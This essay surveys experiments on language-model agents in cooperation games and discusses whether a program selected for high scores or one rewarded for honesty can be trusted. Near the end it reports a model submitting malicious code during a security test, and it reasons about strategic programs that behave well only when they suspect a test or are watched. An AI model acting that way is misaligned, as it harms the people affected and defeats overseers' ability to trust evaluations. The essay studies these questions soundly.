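Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which move is best against any opponent. It shouldn't matter much to a considerate player either, because her sacrifice and her partner's gain grow in proportion. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models nevertheless played differently when payoffs were scaled. Each model played ten-round games against itself, 10,000 in all, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The researchers also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

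| | Cooperation at the least cooperative scale | Cooperation at the most cooperative scale | Effect of "cooperative" instead of "selfish", two smallest scales | Same effect, eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
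| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the numbers in the game were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Qwen3 was far more cooperative when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues say that their data don't establish why, but the models may have mistaken the game's penalties, where lower is better, for rewards. The option counted as cooperation would then look like the way to exploit a partner, so a selfish player would choose it and a cooperative player would avoid it, as Qwen3 did. If this explains even part of the pattern, some of the choices recorded as cooperation were attempts to exploit the partner.

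The effect of scale also varied with the language of the instructions. Within every model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Language alone doesn't explain this difference, because the Arabic and Chinese versions described penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

Changes in wording can also give a model a reason to play differently. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 did not forgive even a single defection unless the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes. Forgiveness is sensible when players can make mistakes, which is also why generous tit for tat does well. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 cooperated in a one-off game presented as a matter of friendship. Its explanation cited the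 lack of any later chance to repair the friendship, as well as "mutual benefit and shared values". People both think and write about friendship this way, so GPT-4 could equally well have been imitating what people write as reasoning about the friendship.

### Giving that helps nobody

A more revealing test makes generosity pointless. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with a probability the players knew.

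If each player contributes the fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens. At a 10 per cent risk, players who contribute nothing keep 36 on average, so contributing makes everyone poorer. At 90 per cent they keep only 4 on average, so contributing leaves everyone much better off. When there is no risk, contributed units are lost for nothing, so neither a selfish player nor a kind one has any reason to contribute.

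The researchers ran 3,950 games, some with the original instructions, which described a climate fund, some with neutral wording, and some with the added statement that a player's own final cash was all that mattered to it. These are the average contributions out of 40 when six copies of a model played together:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
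|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, original wording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| No risk, neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| No risk, only own cash matters | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, only own cash matters | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, only own cash matters | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

With the original wording, four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk of loss as when there was. Only GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money at zero risk, and it still gave its usual fair share at every higher risk unless told that only its own cash mattered. Extreme caution might explain paying to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but not paying when there is no risk. Nor do the contributions seem to come from calculating which plan paid better. When the researchers asked that question separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly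 identified the plan with the better average payoff at both low and high risk, but then contributed about the same amount at both.

Qwen3 also shows that defecting in the last round isn't always cunning. Alongside five programs that always contributed their share, it contributed for nine rounds and then stopped, so the group nearly always missed the target by one contribution. At 90 per cent risk, it gave up a certain 20 units for a one-in-ten chance of 22.

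The most recent models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are both inexpensive. Stronger models may adapt better, but that would have to be tested rather than inferred from their general ability.

### Moral types written into the prompt

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to study how morality evolved. In the main experiments, they placed eight agents, all run by GPT-5-mini, in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers who could hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Two agents cared about everyone, two about those who cared in return, two about their families and two only about themselves. Children inherited their parents' type. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80.

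Over 20 runs in four settings, the universal type survived 12 times, the reciprocal type 10, the family type 8 and the selfish type 4. When food was scarce, the reciprocal type survived most often. When agents couldn't see one another's types, the universal type survived in all four runs, partly because no agent could mistake its behaviour for selfishness.

These results are not evidence about whether GPT-5-mini has moral motives, because Zhou and colleagues wrote each agent's type into its instructions and used a separate step to check that its actions matched that type. The researchers say that individual agents in the simulation are following instructions, and that their only finding is how the types fared.

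Even that finding depends on the definitions of the agent types. Selfish agents had children but did not care for them, and newborns started with so little health that they usually needed food from a parent. Selfish lineages were therefore at a serious disadvantage before anyone refused to cooperate with them. Few selfish people neglect their children that badly, and many tyrants have been devoted parents.

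### Whose points are they?

Strategic cooperation must, by definition, benefit the cooperator, and it is hard to say how a language model benefits in these games. The points are worth nothing to the model, since scoring 5 instead of 3 doesn't leave it any better off afterwards. Even the simple pricing programs had a closer connection to their profits, which shaped how they played later. This makes self-interest a doubtful explanation when a model cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, although it seems the obvious one.

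A model in a game is better described as pursuing a goal that someone has given it, or that it takes the game to have, than as serving its own interests. Bankrupting a relative at Monopoly doesn't make someone greedy. Han and colleagues instructed their players to minimise their own penalties, so a model that defected was following instructions. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, one statement about cash almost eliminated pointless giving by Claude and Gemini, which suggests that their concern for cash came from the prompt. A model might have interests, but scoring well in a game isn't obviously one of them.

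If the partner is a fixed program and the points are worthless, defection harms nobody. It is no more a sign of bad character than capturing an opponent's piece at chess. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection and Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation are therefore both poor evidence of the models' moral character.

Imitation explains more of the results, including why models split a burden equally when there is no burden, and why their play changes with the wording. It also explains some of the defection, since textbooks present defecting as the rational move in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But the models don't simply copy how people play. In the original human version of the catastrophe game, groups reached the target half the time at 90 per cent risk and never at 10 per cent, a much stronger response to risk than most of the models showed.

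Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They then studied the model whose average cooperation rate was closest to that of people, a version of Llama 4. On a regular grid, the model cooperated 29 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent. But people differed from one another more than twice as much as copies of the model did, and the model responded differently from people to what its neighbours had done.

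The models may imitate what people write about fair play more closely than how people behave when they have money to lose. Developers then train them further. Affonso found that which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, though the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

Learning by imitation doesn't rule out a moral motive. Children learn to share partly by copying their parents, and many of them come to care about the people they share with. Generosity that comes from caring differs from a copied habit because it depends on whether the other person benefits. A test could pair a model with a woman who will be paid real money for her points. In half the games the model's last gift reaches her, and in the other half the researchers cancel it and tell the model so beforehand. A model with a habit of splitting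 things equally would give in both cases. A model that cared about her would give only when the money reached her, whether the game was in Arabic or English and whether or not she could find out who had sent it.

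## Trusting a machine selected for cooperation

Most people who use a machine will never be able to run a test like that. They will know that it has cooperated so far, and perhaps something about how its developers made it. Suppose two programs manage people's savings, and both have dealt honestly with every client for years. The developers of one bred it from the programs that scored highest in repeated games, where honesty raised scores. The developers of the other rewarded it for honesty whether or not that raised its score. If the two behave alike, should a client care which one she has?

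### Rewarding the move instead of the score

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built simple machines of both kinds. Their agents used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the pricing programs, and played 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in Volkov's model of anger. Only the "selfish" agent learned from its own points. The other five learned from rewards loosely based on moral theories. The table shows how they played at the end of training, over 100 runs with each pair:

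| Agent | Reward in each round | With the moral agents | With the selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | Defected | Defected |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Deontological (duty-following) | −5 for defecting after the other player cooperated | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Cooperated | Cooperated |
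| Equality | Up to 1, the more equal the two players' points | Exploited the other types in 15–20% of runs | Defected |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Cooperated | Cooperated |

The payoffs explain most of this. Cooperating raises the two players' total by 1 whatever the other player does, so the utilitarian agent always gains by cooperating. The equality agent gets its full reward from both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, because each pays the players equally, and Tennant and colleagues found that it learned to cooperate only after much longer training. The deontological agent never retaliated against the selfish one, since it would have received neither a penalty nor a reward for doing so.

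Tennant's selfish agent doesn't match the honest savings program, because it never cooperated in this game. This was partly because four of the five moral agents never retaliated, so it faced no punishment for exploiting them. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation would have been the best reply, since the agents valued each round at 90 per cent of the one before. A program that learns only from its score can therefore have reason to cooperate with partners who retaliate, as the pricing programs did.

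The selfish agent also cooperated often in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for less alone. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points, while defecting against a cooperator earned only 4. With every moral agent except the equality one, the selfish agent ended in mutual cooperation in more than 55 per cent of runs. Anyone who saw only the final moves of such a run couldn't have told which player had learned from its own points, though it would have been obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

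Rewarding an agent for cooperating doesn't teach it to care about its partner. The kindness agent gets 5 points for making the move the researchers call cooperation. If they changed the game so that this move harmed the other player, the kindness agent would still get 5 points, but the utilitarian agent's reward would fall. The kindness agent is rather like the language models that paid into a pool when there was no catastrophe to prevent.

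Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried something similar with GPT-4o. Instead of rewarding it, they trained two versions on worked solutions to economic games, with the reasoning as well as the choices. One version learned from solutions that maximised the player's own payoff. The other learned from solutions for *homo moralis*, a type of player that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull defined in 2013. In its simplest form, this player values a move at

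(1 − κ) × (what it earns) + κ × (what it would earn if the other player made the same move),

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Such a player therefore cooperates once κ reaches 1/2, even in a single round.

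Lu and colleagues then asked both versions about self-driving cars. Both answered that a car should save the larger number of people. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell if its own family would be riding in it, while the moral version's answers stayed the same whoever the passengers were. In a pricing game, prompts that encouraged collusion led every version to charge more than the competitive price, with the original GPT-4o charging the most and the moral version the least. When the prompts encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less. The moral version's prices also changed the least between the two kinds of prompt.

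This steadiness is what one would hope for from a principled machine, but the evidence is modest. The models had no personal stake in their answers about cars, since they would not be buying one or have family riding in it, and the moral version still raised its prices when prompted. The original GPT-4o, which Lu and colleagues considered too cooperative in the economic games, was the worst of the three for customers.

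### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, and that we can also rely on people without trusting them. Kant's habits, for example, were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in, they might have been late, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on security guards to frighten off anyone who would poison the food.

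By Baier's standard, the client can rely on the program selected for its score but can't trust it, because it is honest only while honesty is profitable. She can trust the other program only if it has something like goodwill, and a history of rewards for honest moves doesn't show that it does.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin wrote that I trust you when I think you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. It isn't enough for our interests to coincide. Two strangers in a leaking boat both want to stop the leak, but neither has to care what happens to the other once they reach land. A shopkeeper who wants a customer to come back has a reason to care what the customer wants. A strategic cooperator can therefore be trustworthy in Hardin's sense, as long as another meeting is likely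 enough.

Hardin's account fits much ordinary business, but it is awkward to apply to a machine because it is hard to say what interests a machine has. The company that sells the savings program does want to keep its clients, so a client could trust the company in Hardin's sense and merely rely on the program. But her money is then safe only if the company can control the program, and the company may know little more than she does about how the program would behave in new conditions.

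Someone who lets a program manage her savings may only need to be able to rely on it. If auditors check the accounts and theft is unprofitable, a strategic program will not steal from her, and she would mainly have reason to worry if the audits stopped. A principled program would be safe without audits if its principles were good, but if they were bad, it could be more dangerous than a strategic one. In Darwin's example, people raised like hive-bees would kill their brothers out of duty, and penalties that would deter a selfish person might not deter them.

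### A machine with no past

Rejecting something merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because they have confirmed it in other ways. One could argue that a machine's cooperative disposition should likewise be judged only by what it is now.

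A trained program is essentially a very long list of numbers. Suppose a broken computer, printing numbers at random, happened to produce an exact copy of the list for one of the savings programs. Nobody would have selected the copy or rewarded it for anything, but it would do whatever the original would do in every situation if run on the same equipment. The client would therefore be equally safe with either program. The original's history can affect her safety only through its effect on the numbers.

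Tennant's agents are simple enough to show how a selfish agent and a kind one could end up behaving identically. Each agent remembers only the last round, which has four possible outcomes, and chooses between two moves, so what it has learned fits in a table of eight scores. Once training and random experiments end, it always picks the move with the higher score for the last outcome, which allows 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of behaviour. Suppose a selfish agent trained in the Stag Hunt and a kindness agent both ended up with cooperation scoring higher after all four outcomes. If the researchers stopped their learning and moved them to the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would always cooperate, because the new payoffs would not change their tables.

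If the researchers let both agents learn and experiment again, the selfish agent would probably start to defect, but the kindness agent would not, because its reward doesn't depend on the points. This difference comes from how each agent would go on learning, and someone who knew that could predict it without knowing how the agents were trained.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan would say that the random copy has no function. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is their function. A heart that came together by chance would have no function, however well it pumped. Millikan accepted that a chance duplicate of a person would, for the same reason, have no beliefs or intentions.

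On this view, the function of honesty in the program bred for its score is to raise that score. If the program steals from a client when theft raises its score and nobody can retaliate, it is not malfunctioning, whereas the program rewarded for honesty would be if it did the same. The distinction is useful to developers, who might repair a fault in the program rewarded for honesty but would need to change the whole method of selection for the one bred for its score. It matters less to the client, who loses the money in either case. Similarly, a surgeon who knew that the chance heart would keep pumping could transplant it without worrying about its function.

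Knowing a disposition's function can also lead to bad predictions. Goslings follow the first large moving thing they see after hatching, a disposition whose function is to keep them near their mother. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made sure some goslings saw him first, and they followed him instead. Selection had produced a rule that worked well enough where the first such thing goslings saw was nearly always their mother. Similarly, a program rewarded for honesty may have learned to do something that merely coincided with honesty during training, such as pleasing the people who scored it.

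The client still has a good reason to ask about the program's history, because she can't examine everything it might do. Kekulé's dream stopped mattering once chemists had better evidence, and four observations of Tennant's agents, one after each possible outcome, would reveal their whole pattern. But a savings program will meet situations that nobody has tried, possibly including a chance to take all the money at once. Its history is evidence of how it might act in them, just as references are evidence about a cashier whom a bank can't watch all the time.

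### What one unrewarded act is worth

Suppose the client thinks that a program is either principled, meaning honest whether or not honesty benefits it, or merely strategic, and that both are equally likely. Success in repeated games doesn't change these odds, no matter how many rounds the program plays, because both kinds of program cooperate when it benefits them.

Then the program passes up a chance to cheat when honesty brings no reward and nobody seems to be watching. Suppose a principled program would do this with probability 0.9. A strategic one would do it with probability 0.2, perhaps because it suspects a trap. The chance that the program is principled rises to

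(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55,

or about 82 per cent. But if the way the developers selected their programs had left only one principled program in five, the same honest act would give

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18/0.34,

or about 53 per cent. The program has done exactly the same thing in both cases. Its history decides whether the client can be fairly confident or might as well toss a coin.

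Modest selection can produce odds like that. If a population starts with equal numbers of principled and strategic programs, and the strategic ones leave 15 per cent more copies each generation because they also gain from undetected cheating, they will outnumber the principled ones by about four to one after ten generations. Selection for high scores can also favour principled programs, if partners avoid anyone who seems to be calculating, as in the envelope game. The client would therefore want to know whether programs could cheat undetected in the games hers came from, and whether cheating raised their scores.

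Cheating would be stronger evidence of the program's character than an honest act. On the same assumptions, a strategic program is eight times as likely to cheat as a principled one, so a single theft would reduce the chance that the program is principled from 50 to 11 per cent, or from 20 to 3.

Repeating the test may help less than expected, because the results may not be independent. If they were, a second honest act would raise the probability from 53 per cent to 84 per cent. But a strategic program that behaved well the first time because it recognised the test will probably recognise it again. The first result is also less informative if strategic programs are good at spotting tests. If a strategic program would behave honestly in 80 per cent of such tests instead of 20 per cent, one honest act would raise a probability of 50 per cent only to 53 per cent.

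A history of rewards for honesty would improve the starting odds considerably in Tennant's simulation, because the computer rewarded or penalised every move. It would improve them less for a language model, because developers can reward only the conduct they notice, and a strategic model would also be honest when observed. Such training at least doesn't reward undetected cheating, as selection for high scores does, unless the developers also reward results that cheating can produce.

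The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the program is honest out of habit, which was a serious rival explanation in the transfer tests on language models. Suppose principle, strategy and habit are equally likely initially, and that a program acting from habit also passes the test with probability 0.9. One honest act then reduces the chance of strategy from 33 to 10 per cent, but raises principle and habit equally, to 45 per cent each. The client might be content with habitual honesty while her affairs stay ordinary, but in an unusual case the habitual response could be wrong.

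### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Suppose the savings program has learned to answer every question about an account truthfully. A thief phones, pretends to be the client, and asks which of her accounts has the weakest security. A program that has learned only the rule will tell him, whereas one that has learned that honesty is meant to protect clients might recognize that this answer would harm her.

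In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI gives a similar reason for revising its description of how its models should behave. It argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

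Learning the reasons for a principle is different from being moved by them. Hume's knave could write an excellent essay on why people should be honest without being moved to be honest himself. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often went ahead with such an attack even though, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people.

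Asking a program what it thinks is right is a poor test of its character. A principled program and a strategic one would both give the approved answer, so the answer barely helps us tell them apart. Lu and colleagues' results on self-driving cars have this weakness because they also consist of answers to questions. Their pricing results are better evidence because the models had to act.

Developers also disagree about what to teach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue. OpenAI's update removed a section on loving humanity while cutting what it called style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. If trust depends on goodwill, as Baier thought, the objection is fair. For someone who only needs to rely on the model,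 clear rules have an advantage because it is easier to tell when the model has broken one.

Under one of the new rules, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. A model that causes harm in a test then can't be excused on the grounds that it thought nothing was at stake. This makes its failures more informative, but not its successes, because a strategic model that suspects a test already has a reason to behave well.

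Models that act on reasons might also reach conclusions that nobody wants. A savings program might decide that its client would be better off if it locked her money away until she was seventy. According to OpenAI's document, as Mowshowitz quotes it, models should not privately decide what someone "really" wants, but should raise such considerations and leave the decision to the person. They should also support human attempts to correct them or shut them down.

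A client can be less sure of a program's motives if it reliably accepts correction. Suppose honest management would gain her £1,000 and a strategic program would steal £4,000 as soon as it could. Hiring the program is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance that it is principled is above 80 per cent. The 82 per cent chance that follows from equal odds and one unrewarded honest act is just enough, but the 53 per cent chance is far too low. If she can see every transaction and stop the program before it takes more than £1,000, the chance need only be a little over 50 per cent, and she could reasonably hire the program in either case.
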